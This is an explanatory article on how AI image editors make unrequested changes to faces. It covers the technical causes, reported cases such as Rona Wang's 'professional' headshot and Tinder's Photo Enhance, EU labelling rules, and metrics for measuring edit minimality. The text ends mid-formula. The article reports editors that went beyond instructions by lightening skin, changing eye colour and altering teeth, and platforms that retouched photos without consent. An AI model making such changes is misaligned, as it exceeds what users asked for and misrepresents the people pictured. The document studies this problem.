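# Measuring unrequested aesthetic drift in AI image editing and generation

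## How AI image editors redraw a photograph

An AI image editor takes a photograph (the source image) and a few words saying what to change (the instruction) and produces a new picture. Current editors can add an object, replace a background or change someone's clothes in seconds, but they also change things that nobody mentioned. Critics say that when these unrequested changes affect a face, they tend to make the person lighter-skinned, younger and closer to conventional standards of beauty. Drift is unrequested change that leans in one direction on average over many images.

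In July 2026, Mischa Anouk Smith, the news and features editor of Marie Claire's UK edition, described a typical complaint in *AI Edited My Face Without Asking. At First I Laughed It Off*. Her partner had photographed her in a spotted outfit with one arm held out, as if she were walking a dog, and used an AI tool to add a dalmatian. The tool added the dog, but it also gave Smith a beaming smile with straight white teeth, higher cheekbones, smoother skin and tidier eyebrows. Her partner did not notice. A follow-up request to turn her into Cruella de Vil produced a tighter smile and tauter skin. Smith does not name the tool, and a single photograph cannot show whether it treats most faces this way. But adding the dog required only some space beside her and perhaps a leash in her hand, not a different face. Such changes are possible because of how AI editors work.

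### From photograph to numbers and back

Traditional photo software changes only the pixels a user selects. Most current AI editors generate a completely new picture, using the source image as a guide. OpenAI and Google publish little about how their image models work, so the clearest descriptions come from developers who release technical reports.

An AI image editor first compresses the photograph using a program called an autoencoder. Its encoder turns a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers called a latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into a picture. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an Alibaba image model in which each cell of the grid represents a patch of 16 by 16 pixels and holds 64 numbers. A colour photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million values, while its latent contains about 262,000, or one-twelfth as many.

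Compression reduces the computation needed to generate an image, but it loses detail. Developers measure the loss by encoding and then decoding a picture and comparing the result with the original. A common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures pixel error in decibels, with higher scores meaning less error. The Qwen autoencoder scores 33.4 on a standard set of photographs, which corresponds to a typical error of about five steps on the 255-step brightness scale of each colour. Older autoencoders did worse. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), a report on an editor from Black Forest Labs, reports 31.1 for the company's own autoencoder and 25.0 for an early one from the Stable Diffusion family, which correspond to errors of about seven and fourteen steps.

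The loss is uneven across a picture. *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026) notes that small regions showing rare objects have larger errors. Faces are often small too. In a full-length photograph, a face might be 64 pixels across and cover roughly four by four cells in the Qwen grid. The autoencoder's quality therefore affects likeness. *Both Semantics and Reconstruction Matter* (2025) compared editors built on different encoders and found that weak reconstruction led to visible mismatches with the input, while an encoder that kept fine detail produced more consistent facial features.

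The middle step is generation, and many current editors use a method called flow matching. During training, the software takes the latent of a finished picture, x, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

z = (1 − t)x + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t, the latent of the source image and the instruction. It learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new image, the software starts with pure noise and moves in small steps the opposite way, and the network makes a new prediction at each step. The decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. Fifty steps is common, although the Qwen Team also trained a fast version that needs four. Diffusion models, an older and closely related family, also learn to remove noise step by step.

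The source image enters this process only as information. In FLUX.1 Kontext, the software attaches the source's latent to the sequence of values that the network processes, so any part of the source can influence any part of the new picture, but nothing copies the source across. The network has learned from pairs of "before" and "after" pictures that areas the instruction does not mention usually stay the same, and it redraws them accordingly. It models p(x | y, c), the probability of each possible output x given the source image y and the instruction c. Many outputs are plausible answers to "add a dalmatian", including some in which faces differ slightly from those in the source. The random noise at the start helps determine which one the user gets.

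Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *SpotEdit*, call this full-image regeneration and question whether it is necessary. They followed an edit with the instruction "Add a scarf to the dog" through fifty steps and found that some regions matched the source very early, while others kept changing until the last step. Their method detects the settled regions and reuses the source's latent there. This made editing 1.7 to 1.9 times faster on two test sets and kept the background closer to the original. The reused latent cells still pass through the decoder, so the pixels in those regions are also reconstructions.

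Two separate errors can thus alter an area that the user wanted left alone. Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues measured them separately in *Déjà-VAE* (2026). They first encoded and decoded 179 images 25 times without the editing network. With the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the PSNR fell by 12.5 decibels between the fifth round and the twenty-fifth. The editing network adds its own changes, even when the instruction is to keep the image unchanged. When the researchers corrected only one of the two errors, fifty such instructions in a row degraded the picture almost as badly as when they corrected neither. Correcting both kept it nearly intact.

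For a single edit like Smith's, the network is a more likely cause of the changes than the autoencoder. One pass through a good autoencoder shifts colours slightly and blurs fine texture, which might account for some smoothing of the skin but would not raise someone's cheekbones or give them a new smile.

Some editors, including several built into chat assistants, generate a picture as a sequence of codes instead of removing noise. This is called autoregressive generation, which language models also use to write text one piece at a time. These editors also rebuild the picture from a compressed form. *Prompt-Guided Image Editing with Masked Logit Nudging in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that rounding image features to a fixed list of codes causes small but perceptible deviations, which spread during decoding.

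### Masks and pasted-back pixels

A user can restrict an edit with a mask, a second image that marks where changes may occur. Filling in the masked area is usually called inpainting. In the convention described in the *Inpainting* guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models, the model fills in the white areas and the black areas are meant to stay the same. A mask often doesn't guarantee that the rest of the image will stay unchanged. The guide warns that models trained specifically for inpainting are more likely to alter the area outside the mask, because they are trained to produce a natural transition between the old and new parts.

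In some commercial tools, the mask constrains the edit even less. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, a user quoted the company's documentation for gpt-image-1, which described the mask as guidance whose exact shape the model may not follow. The user added that the model regenerates the whole image even with a mask, redrawing the unmasked part as closely as it can.

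The only way to keep an area exactly as it was is to copy the original pixels back after the decoder has finished. *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* gives a formula in which each pixel of the final image takes the source's value inside the protected area and the generated value elsewhere, so the protected area is bit-for-bit identical to the source. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends the same method for any part that must remain pixel-identical: "composite the approved edit into the original."

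Some software blends the old and new areas while both are still latents, and the decoder then reconstructs the whole image. *Towards Seamless Borders* (2025) shows that this can leave visible breaks in colour, because the autoencoder was trained on complete pictures, not combinations of two. Pasting the original pixels back after decoding avoids reconstruction error, but it can leave a visible seam where the generated part has slightly different light or colour. A strict boundary can also block changes that the edit needs, such as the shadow that an added dog should cast outside it.

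*PromptPack* (Zalewski, Munir and colleagues, 2026), a method from the chip maker NVIDIA, deals with this by sorting pixels into three groups. "Modify" covers the core of the edit, "Permit" the places that may change if the edit requires it, and "Keep" the places that must not change. The software lets the edit grow from Modify into Permit but never into Keep, and after decoding it restores the source pixels outside the final edited area. In tests with three editors, this cut the pixel error in protected regions to nearly zero. For Smith's photograph, the pavement beside her would be Modify, her hand and the ground under the dog would be Permit, and her face would be Keep. The method gives less protection when the request concerns the head. Adding a hat, for example, changes the hairline and puts a shadow on the forehead, so part of the face must be allowed to change.

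Most people who use a consumer app rely on the instruction alone, without drawing a mask or pasting parts of the original back. The developers' advice suggests that a short instruction may not be enough. In OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.6 guide, a sample prompt for changing a woman's clothes includes an instruction to keep her recognisable, with the same face, skin colour, build and pose as before. Another sample, which places a dog next to a woman, ends with "Do not change anything else."

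Settings also affect how much an edit changes the photograph. For some earlier models, OpenAI documents an option that controls how much effort goes into matching the input, "especially facial features", and its default is low. Newer models instead have a "complexity" setting, which controls how much the model plans before it draws. According to OpenAI's *image generation* guide, the default is high, but higher complexity can "introduce unwanted changes". OpenAI suggests a lower setting for focused edits.

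### Generating a face from words alone

Text-to-image generation works in largely the same way as editing, going from noise to latent to pixels, but it has no source image, so only the words guide it. In FLUX.1 Kontext, the same network edits when it receives a source image and creates a picture from scratch when it doesn't.

A picture generated from text alone has no source image to compare it with, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. If a user types "a woman walking a dalmatian" and gets a young woman with pale skin and perfect teeth, the picture follows the prompt, which left her age, skin and teeth open. Nobody can say that the model lightened her skin or straightened her teeth, because no earlier version of her exists. A researcher can generate a thousand such pictures and compare them with an outside standard, such as the population of a country, but the answer depends on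 the standard chosen. With an edit, the source image is the standard. If the skin is lighter in the output than in the source, something in the process lightened it, possibly just a change in the scene's lighting.

Evidence from image generation and evidence from editing are related, because editors are often built from generators. Batifol and colleagues took a finished text-to-image model and trained it further on millions of editing examples. The Qwen Team trained one network on both tasks, starting with a 9:1 ratio of text-to-image to editing examples and later moving to 7:3. Tendencies learned from generating faces could therefore carry over into edits, but a skewed set of generated faces does not prove that the same model alters real ones.

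### Where a preference for certain faces could enter

An editor's habits come from its training, including the data it learns from, and from the software around it. The *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, describes a collection of 1.6 billion examples, made up of 900 million captioned pictures and 700 million editing pairs. People are the main subject of about a fifth of the captioned pictures that the developers kept. The developers made some of the editing pairs by running other AI editors on existing images to produce the "after" picture. If one of those editors smoothed skin while adding a hat, the new model could learn to smooth skin when it adds a hat. Batifol and colleagues make the general point that models trained on synthetic pairs inherit the shortcomings of whatever produced those pairs.

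Developers then filter the data. FireRed's team kept just over 100 million of its 1.6 billion examples. Among other checks, it dropped images that got poor ratings from programs that predict how appealing people will find a picture. It also removed AI-generated pictures, because they tend to have smooth textures and uniform lighting. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports that its developers discarded every image with an aesthetics score below 60. These programs rate the whole picture, including its composition. If the scores also rise with the attractiveness of the person in it, the filter removes ordinary faces along with bad photographs. The selection can get stricter as training goes on. The Qwen Team applied no aesthetic filter in its first, low-resolution stage, added one later, and hand-picked images for the final 10,000 training steps to ensure high aesthetic quality.

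Editing pairs need a different check because the two pictures must be compared. Developers often use a VLM judge, a vision-language model that takes both images and text and scores edited images. In *CameraEditor* (2026), the judge receives the original and edited pictures side by side and rates the pair from 0 to 10 on five criteria. The pair stays in the training set only if it reaches the minimum on all five. Researchers also use VLM judges to test finished editors. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) used a VLM judge to score each edit out of ten for carrying out the instruction and again for leaving everything else alone, and kept the lower score.

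After the main training, the model goes through preference tuning, which pushes it toward pictures that score highly with people or with a reward model. A reward model is a program that scores images, often after training on people's choices between pictures. In a common version of preference tuning, the software generates several pictures for the same request, scores them, and adjusts the network to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The outcome depends on which images the reward model scores highly, and some reward models may score certain faces higher than others. People's choices also have known quirks. Batifol and colleagues observed that when testers simply ask people which image they prefer, the winners often have over-saturated colours, blurred backgrounds and a uniform style.

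The Qwen Team used five reward models. The aesthetic and portrait rewards apply only to text-to-image generation, and the portrait reward favours realistic skin texture, which should work against an airbrushed look. For edits, one reward measures whether the model followed the instruction, and another measures whether unmodified regions and the person's identity still match the source. FireRed's developers added a similar safeguard, penalising the model during training when the person's identity in its output differs from that in the correct "after" picture. But all five Qwen rewards train the same network, so a bias learned from generating portraits could still appear in its edits.

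The last influence is prompt rewriting. Many prompts are short, and some systems use a language model to rewrite them before they reach the image model. The Qwen Team built its rewriter by taking detailed picture descriptions, removing details such as lighting and texture, and training a model to put them back. It then tuned the rewriter with rewards for the resulting pictures, including one for aesthetic quality. A request for "a portrait of a nurse" can therefore reach the image model with a description of flattering light that the user never mentioned. For edits, the team trained the rewriter to stay close to the instruction and take account of what is already in the photograph.

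## When a change counts as unrequested

To measure drift, an evaluator must first decide which changes the user's instruction covers. Sometimes this is easy. For example, a request to add a dog to a photograph doesn't cover changes to the owner's teeth. It is harder when the edit requires new detail, as when turning a head exposes a cheek that the camera never recorded. It is also harder when the instruction is broad, since "make this look professional" could justify many different changes.

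### Four classes of change

Every visible difference between the source and edited images falls into one of four classes, depending on how it relates to the instruction.

| Class | Test | Example for "put a hat on her" |
|---|---|---|
| Named | The user's words describe the change. | The hat |
| Needed | No believable picture could follow the instruction without the change. | Hair hidden under the hat, a shadow on the forehead |
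| Left open | The picture would follow the instruction equally well with or without the change. | Smoother skin, whiter teeth |
| Contrary | The change makes the picture follow the instruction less well, or not at all. | A face that is no longer hers |

Unrequested changes are those that are left open or contrary.

A change is needed if the requested edit can't be made without it. Adding a hat to a picture of a woman doesn't require changing her skin, so a change to her skin is not needed. If the instruction is to turn her head, the software has to invent the side of her face that the source image doesn't show. But if the visible cheek has freckles and the invented one has none, the instruction doesn't account for the difference. Each invented cheek might look plausible on its own, but it would be drift if the invented cheeks were smoother than the visible ones across hundreds of edits.

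Another practical test is to run the same instruction several times. If one output has the hat and the original skin, the new skin in the others was unnecessary. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a request to add glasses can subtly alter a person's hair and skin, and builds a training method on a similar comparison. The software generates a group of candidate edits, and a vision-language model lists what each one failed to do and what it changed beyond the instruction. A language model merges the lists and removes any change "requested or directly implied" by the instruction. The vision-language model then checks every candidate against the merged list, and training rewards those with fewer faults. On 600 test images, the retrained editor changed pixels outside the target area 8.4% less than the original FLUX.1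 Kontext did. Its average score on four editing benchmarks also rose from 5.21 to 5.88, so at least some of the original editor's changes were unnecessary.

Other researchers make similar distinctions in their instructions to VLM judges. *TECCI* (2026) has its judge list the requested, delivered and unintended changes, and check facial features and lighting for unintended ones. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) tells its judge to treat the blocked view of something behind a newly added object as an intended change, so "intended" here includes changes that the edit makes necessary.

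How the judge turns its findings into a score also matters. *Generative Visual Chain-of-Thought for Image Editing* (2026) uses a separate scale for overediting, on which 9 or 10 means that only what was necessary changed. An editor that returns the same picture gets top marks on that scale and zero for carrying out the edit. *MTEdit* (2026) combines the two in one score, and an edit with "a limited unrequested change" can still earn 8 out of 10, so a slightly whiter smile could easily go unnoticed in the score.

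These judging prompts group changes that the instruction left open with changes that defeat the user's purpose. The two are worth separating because many people might defend the first kind, but few would defend the second.

### Vague instructions

In July 2023 Rona Wang, an Asian American student at MIT, uploaded a photo of herself in a red MIT sweatshirt to an image tool called Playground AI and asked for "a professional LinkedIn profile photo". According to The Boston Globe's *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more ‘professional’* (2023), the result was nearly identical to her selfie, except for lighter skin and blue eyes.

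"Professional" describes the purpose of the photo but doesn't specify how to edit it. A jacket, a plain background or softer light would all have suited that purpose. Lighter skin and blue eyes were not needed, because Wang could have had a professional photo with her own skin and eyes. These two changes are best classed as contrary, because people use a LinkedIn photo to recognise someone they have met or are about to meet, and a photo with the wrong eye colour is worse for that.

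Suhail Doshi, the founder of Playground AI, replied to Wang that the models "aren't instructable like that" and that the tool could not preserve a person's identity while restyling a photo. This may explain the change, but the change still counts as unrequested. He also asked the Globe whether a single roll of a one would prove that a die was biased. He was right that one picture cannot establish drift, but it can establish an overedit, a single unrequested change that anyone can see by comparing the two images. Wang was also cautious, telling the Globe that the result might have been a blip, or that the developers might have trained the tool on professional photos of mostly white people. The AI Incident Database's *AI Photo Filter Lightens Skin, Changes Eye Color in Student's 'Professional' Image* goes further and describes the case as "highlighting the racial bias in the training data".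 The only news report it lists is the Globe's, which contains no examination of that data.

Two made-up requests show where the boundaries lie in more ordinary edits. Suppose someone uploads a dim photo of a woman in a white shirt and types "fix the lighting". Her face has to come out brighter, so lighter skin pixels are needed. But the same light falls on her shirt. In a simple model, the brightness of a surface in a photograph is the light falling on it multiplied by the share of light it reflects:

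brightness = light × reflectance

More light raises the brightness of skin and shirt in the same proportion. If the skin measures 20 and the shirt 40 before the edit, and the shirt measures 70 afterwards, the skin should measure 35. A reading of 45 would mean that the edit had lightened the skin itself. (The comparison only works if both surfaces face the same light, the shirt has not reached pure white, and the measurements are of light intensity instead of the adjusted values in an ordinary image file.)

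Suppose the request is "make this a good headshot". Cropping to the head and shoulders is needed if the source image shows the whole body. Blurring the background or tidying a stray hair is left open. Pimples and moles are harder to classify. Removing a pimple is left open, because it will be gone in a week and a picture without it is still a fair likeness. Removing a mole is closer to contrary, because the person will still have it when they arrive for an interview. Narrowing the nose is clearly contrary, even if the result is flattering.

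Some instructions are ambiguous even when they name an object. Given the instruction "Include a delicious cake", Chen and colleagues' own system added the cake but replaced the dish already there. They call the instruction ambiguous and present the result as a failure. "Include" suggests adding to what is there, so if there was room for both, the system did not need to replace the dish. The classes help less with an instruction such as "make this person normal", which BBC Wales tested, because the whole result depends on what counts as normal.

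### Enhancement without an instruction

Platforms sometimes edit people's pictures without any instruction from them. In 2025 YouTube altered some Shorts, its short vertical videos, after their creators uploaded them. Tubefilter (2025) traced viewers' suspicions to June. In August the musician Rhett Shull published a video about the changes, with examples from his own channel and others. Rick Beato, another musician, said his hair looked strange and he almost seemed to be wearing makeup. Ynetnews' *YouTube secretly tests AI video retouching without creators’ consent* described smoother skin, sharper folds in shirts and slightly altered ears.

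YouTube's head of editorial, Rene Ritchie, said this was an experiment on selected Shorts. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes him as saying that it used "traditional machine learning technology to unblur, denoise and improve clarity", much as a smartphone does while recording, and that it involved no generative AI. If so, the case is weak evidence about editors that redraw a whole picture. Software that removes visual noise can also smooth away pores and fine lines, because noise and these skin details both appear as small variations in brightness.

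Tinder's Photo Enhance feature is closer to the subject. The company presented it in March 2026 as a way to improve lighting and clarity. A writer for the Australian outlet Star Observer recounts in *Tinder Is Using AI to Quietly ‘Fix’ Your Photos* that they later found the setting already on and that it had altered one of their profile photos. Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Pauses AI Photo Enhancement Feature After Consent Issues* reports that another user, Jeni Rubin, returned to the app after a month to find a notification about the tool and a changed photo. "Those are not my teeth," she said. "That's not what my mouth looks like." Tinder said that the feature affected a small number of users and that the company had paused the rollout.

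When there is no instruction, every change the software makes is unrequested from the user's point of view. The four classes are still useful if applied to the company's stated purpose, which is the nearest thing to an instruction. Tinder said the feature should make photos "clearer and better lit – not to make you look different." By that standard, a brighter exposure is a named change and new teeth are a contrary one. Rubin's result would have failed this standard even if she had switched the tool on herself.

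### Two defences of broad changes

A vague request leaves the software free to choose only among ways of achieving the user's purpose. Someone who asks for a good headshot and gives no further details has left decisions such as the background colour to the software, as they might leave them to a photographer. They have little ground for complaint if the background is grey and they would have preferred blue. Giving them different eyes goes beyond that freedom, and a photographer with the same brief would not do it.

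A vague request also cannot explain why changes consistently go in one direction. If "professional" leaves skin tone open, it permits darker skin as much as lighter skin, and the results should vary both ways. If an editor lightened most faces in response to that word, the cause would have to be something the editor had learned to associate with it. Vagueness is no defence at all when the request is narrow, such as adding a hat. *MTEdit* tells its judge not to assume that an instruction authorises unrelated changes. Researchers can avoid arguments about what a user meant by testing editors with narrow instructions, where the needed changes are few and easy to list.

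The other defence is that many users would welcome the improvement, which may well be true. People who liked their new picture had little reason to post about it, so the complaints about Tinder and YouTube don't measure how many users were unhappy. However, this defence treats three separate questions as one: what the user asked for, what the user would approve of after seeing it, and what the person in the picture accepts.

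Whether a change was requested depends on the user's instruction. If a model whitens someone's teeth without being asked to, a measurement of unrequested change should count that edit, even if the user is delighted with it.

The user decides whether they endorse a change, and finding out whether they do requires a fair comparison. They need to see the source image next to the edit, because people can miss changes even to a face they know well, as Smith's partner did with the dalmatian picture. They also need to see a third image with only the requested change. Otherwise, a user who likes the hat they requested may appear to endorse the new nose that came with it.

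The third question arises when one person edits a photo of another, because the user's approval does not stand in for the approval of the person pictured. EU law makes this explicit for the most serious kind of edit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, prohibits using AI to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their own consent. The prohibition does not cover mere enhancement of an existing intimate image, such as a new background or more contrast. No comparable ban covers a slimmer jaw or paler skin in a holiday photo, although these edits also affect the person pictured.

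### Yardsticks for faces generated from text

The four classes apply only when there is a source image, so a researcher studying faces generated from text has to compare those faces with an outside standard. Three obvious standards are the real population, the photographs the model trained on, and an even spread across groups.

The same set of images can lean in opposite directions when compared with different baselines, and each comparison can be correct. Suppose a model produces 1,000 images for the prompt "a nurse" and 700 of them show light-skinned people, while 60% of the country's nurses and 80% of the nurses in the training photographs are light-skinned. The model leans ten percentage points toward light skin compared with the country's nurses, ten points away from it compared with the training data, and twenty points toward it compared with an even split between light and dark skin.

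The real population is the natural baseline for asking whether the pictures misrepresent the world. But the researcher has to choose which population to use. Nurses in Brazil, nurses worldwide and all adults in the user's own country would give different results, and a short prompt rarely makes clear which one applies. The comparison is also easier for some features than others. A census can record age but not attractiveness, so a researcher studying attractiveness would need a panel to rate photographs of a representative sample.

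Comparing a model's output with its training photographs shows whether the model exaggerated a pattern in the data or only reproduced it. This helps identify the cause, but a model that perfectly copied a skewed collection would pass. Outsiders also can't make the comparison without access to the collection.

An even spread is a chosen goal, and it makes most sense when the aim is for every group to be equally visible. What counts as even depends on how the researcher divides people up. An even spread across two skin shades differs from one across ten, and giving every age from 18 to 90 the same share would make very old people far more common in the pictures than in life.

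A researcher can avoid some of these choices by comparing two prompts, such as "a person" and "a professional person". If the second produces paler faces, the model associates "professional" with paler skin, whatever the right mix of skin tones might be. The comparison cannot show whether the faces for "a person" were already skewed.

### The EU's threshold for a substantial alteration

The EU AI Act addresses when an edit is large enough to matter, although for a different purpose. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. It exempts systems that assist with standard editing and those that do not "substantially alter" the input or its meaning.

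The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December. That day, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that the later date had taken effect and that the EU was still drafting common technical standards for the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

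The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, treat an alteration as substantial if it significantly manipulates the input or its meaning, considering factors such as the format and any change in meaning, style or intent. They exempt from marking noise reduction, red-eye removal, minor colour correction and ordinary lightening or darkening. Edits that require marking include face replacement, "substantial facial modification" and "altering the body shape or the skin colour of a person".

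This is the same distinction as in the lighting example above. Brightening a photograph is exempt, but changing someone's skin colour is not. An edit like Wang's would need a mark if a provider offered the tool in the EU today. It is less clear whether smaller beauty edits would. The exempt list also includes "other non-substantive edits for cosmetic and technical purposes", which might cover slightly smoother skin. Higher cheekbones and a different smile could count as substantial facial modification, but the Commission gives no measurement for deciding this and calls for a case-by-case assessment.

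The threshold also does not depend on what the user asked for. A film studio that deliberately changes an actor's skin colour exceeds the threshold, while an editor that slightly smooths every face without being asked may not. If a user asks for a dog to be added and this changes the substance of the picture, the image can require a mark, but the mark does not indicate whether the owner's face changed too. Providers do not have to record the history of an image's modifications, so a viewer who detects the mark may learn that AI altered the picture but not what it altered.

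The Act does little to help people whose pictures are edited for personal use. Professional users must visibly label deep fakes, meaning realistic AI-made or AI-altered content that would falsely appear authentic. This duty does not apply to people who edit for purely personal reasons. In the Commission's example of a family Christmas card containing deep fakes, the provider of the AI system must mark the images, but the person who made the card does not have to label them. For professional users who depict real people, the Commission points to data protection law and national rules on the use of a person's image.

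## Measuring how much an edit changed

Edit minimality is how little an edit changes beyond what the instruction requires. Research papers usually call it preservation or consistency. They measure it by comparing pixels, comparing visual patterns, running face-recognition software, using a VLM as a judge, or listing the changes by name. These methods can give different results for the same picture because each one misses certain kinds of change.

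### Comparing pixels

The simplest measure subtracts one picture from the other and averages the squared difference over the N pixels outside a mask that covers the requested edit:

mean squared error = (1/N) Σ (source pixel − edited pixel)²

*GIE-Bench* (Qian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 1,080 editing instructions for 856 photographs. A language model named the object to be edited, other software outlined it, and people checked the outline. The software also aligned the original and edited pictures before comparing them, because otherwise an editor that shifted the whole scene by a few pixels would appear to have changed almost everything.

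A colour version of the measure works within a single face. It uses CIELAB, a way of describing colour by its lightness (L) and its position on two colour scales (a and b), and calculates the distance between the old and new colours:

ΔE = √((ΔL)² + (Δa)² + (Δb)²)

In *Localize, Don't Beautify*, Ilyosbekov (2026) asked five current commercial editors to preview a facelift or nose surgery on synthetic faces. Every request included an instruction not to smooth the skin or change its tone. Even so, the median colour difference was 3.14 in the part of the upper face that should not have changed, about half the 6.6 measured in the region to be edited. Pasting only the edited target region onto the original image reduced the unrequested difference to 0.04, while the requested difference was still 6.1. The study was small, with 15 main test images based on eight invented people and one output for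 each combination of settings.

An average colour difference doesn't show what changed. A smoother forehead and a slight colour cast over the whole face could both produce a value of 3. The mask also causes errors, because needed changes such as shadows can fall outside it. *ConserveEdit* (2026) therefore adds a margin around the target where some change is acceptable.

### Comparing patterns

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures instead of single pixels. For matching windows x and y, it uses the average brightness μ, the variance σ² and the covariance σₓᵧ, which measures how far the two patterns rise and fall together:

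SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The software averages the result over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

SSIM detects blur and lost texture well but is poor at detecting a uniform change in brightness. Suppose an editor lightens a cheek from an average of 120 to 140 on the 255-step brightness scale without changing its texture. The variance and covariance stay the same, so only the brightness part of the formula changes, and the score falls from 1 to just 0.988. Someone who knows the person might easily notice the difference.

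Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both pictures through a neural network trained on images and compares the network's internal responses, or features, at several layers:

LPIPS = Σ over layers of the average of ‖w · (features of x − features of y)‖²

The weights w come from people's judgments of which pictures look more alike, and a lower score means a smaller difference. LPIPS is less sensitive to tiny shifts than a pixel comparison is, but a user can't tell from its single number whether a nose or a curtain changed. Researchers also compare pictures using CLIP and DINO, two networks that summarise an image's content as a list of numbers. These summaries can stay almost the same when the editor alters a detail, such as a woman's cheekbones, because the picture still shows the same subject.

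Evidence on how well these scores match human opinion is mixed. Qian and colleagues asked people to rate preservation in 100 examples and found that the automatic scores ranked the editors in nearly the same order, with rank correlations from 0.83 to 0.95. *Evaluating Image Editing with LLMs* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of 5,120 edits from 20 experts, including a separate rating for content preservation, and found that widely used automatic measures matched the ratings only weakly. The results probably differ partly because Qian and colleagues left out the edited region and ranked only a handful of editors by their averages. A measure that ranks editors correctly on average can still be unreliable for a single photograph.

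### Comparing identities

Face-recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its developers train it to give similar lists for two photos of the same person and different lists for different people. The usual similarity score for embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Face-recognition software is trained to recognise people despite differences in lighting, expression and make-up, which makes it less sensitive to the changes a beauty filter might make. In Ilyosbekov's tests, the most common failure was "generic beautification", meaning smoother skin, brighter teeth and slightly larger eyes. Eight of the facelift previews came from OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst with no pasting back, and all scored at least 0.76, well above Ilyosbekov's rough threshold of 0.6 for the same identity. Yet the published examples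 from this editor also show smoother foreheads and fewer wrinkles around the eyes, which nobody had requested.

A low score can be misleading too. The same editor's previews of nose surgery had a median of 0.59, but the instruction asked for a differently shaped nose. The 0.6 threshold is not a general standard, because suitable thresholds vary with the software and with how often the user can tolerate a false match.

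### Asking a VLM judge

A VLM judge can take the instruction into account, which the other scores can't do without a mask. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) prompts the judge to score only preservation, from 0 to 10, and not to penalise changes that the edit needs. In *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026), the judge uses the same checklist for every editor, written before scoring, and deducts up to five points for each item. A checklist makes the scores easier to explain, but one written before anyone has seen the edit could leave out an unexpected change such as whiter teeth.

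*GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 editors on 1,200 cases based on requests that people had posted online. It scored preservation separately from instruction following and visual quality. VLM judges agreed with people more often when choosing the better of two edits than when scoring each edit separately. The paper's own preservation judge agreed with experts on 81.8% of pairs on average, compared with 76.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

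When a judge compares two edits, its verdict can depend on which one it sees first. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested five judges and found that swapping the order reversed up to 60.9% of decisions. Repeating the comparison in the same order reversed only 1.0% to 10.5%. An evaluator can at least show each pair in both orders and discard the verdicts that change. When scoring edits one at a time, the judges gave higher marks if the prompt included a made-up claim that most people liked the edit.

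Judges and pixel measures can also give different results. In *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, some changes to an editor's settings significantly lowered SSIM but not the judge's preservation score. The extra changes to the images may have been too small to matter, or the judge may have failed to detect them. A person has to look at the pictures to find out which.

### Naming the changes

A list of changes is easier to check than a score. *What Changed?* (Baraldi, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2025) introduces DICE, which makes such a list in two steps. First, a vision-language model compares the source and edited images without being given the instruction, and draws a box around each object that the editor added, removed or altered. A second model is then given the instruction and labels each difference by whether it fits. If the instruction was to remove a frisbee and the editor also removed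 a dog, DICE should report both removals and mark the dog's as unwanted.

DICE expresses unwanted change as a share of the picture's area. Across five older editors, this ranged from 19.1% for InstructDiffusion to 40.5% for HIVE, and the ranking broadly matched people's ratings. DICE is weakest at finding the differences. Its second model judged changes correctly 85.4% of the time when people had already marked them, but the first model, which has to find them, scored only 22.3 out of 100 on average precision, a standard measure of whether it draws the right boxes. The first model also looks for changes to whole objects, so it is not suited to detecting a slightly narrower nose.

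*Agent Banana* (2026) lists the objects in the scene and their attributes before and after each edit, then checks whether the objects the user did not mention still have the same attributes. The largest study of overediting in faces uses a similar method.

### A million images of celebrities

Nair and colleagues tested six editors on 1,066 celebrity photographs from the CelebA and CelebSET collections. Each editor took every photo through 35 sessions of four instructions, working on its own previous output after the first step. In one session, the instructions called for square glasses, then a wool hat, then a knit hat instead, then rectangular sunglasses. The test produced about 200,000 sessions and about a million images, counting the starting photo in each session.

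The researchers drew the instructions from a list of 169 attributes, such as "crimson red hair" or "stetson hat", covering hair, accessories and head position. They excluded changes to the nose, the jaw, make-up and facial expressions. The 35 sessions contain 140 instructions, so the tests cannot have used every attribute.

To measure identity preservation, the researchers compared each edited face with other photographs of the same celebrity and kept the highest similarity. If S₀ is the score of the starting photo and Sₖ is the score after edit k, the average loss over K edits is:

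loss = (1/K) Σ (S₀ − Sₖ)/S₀ × 100%

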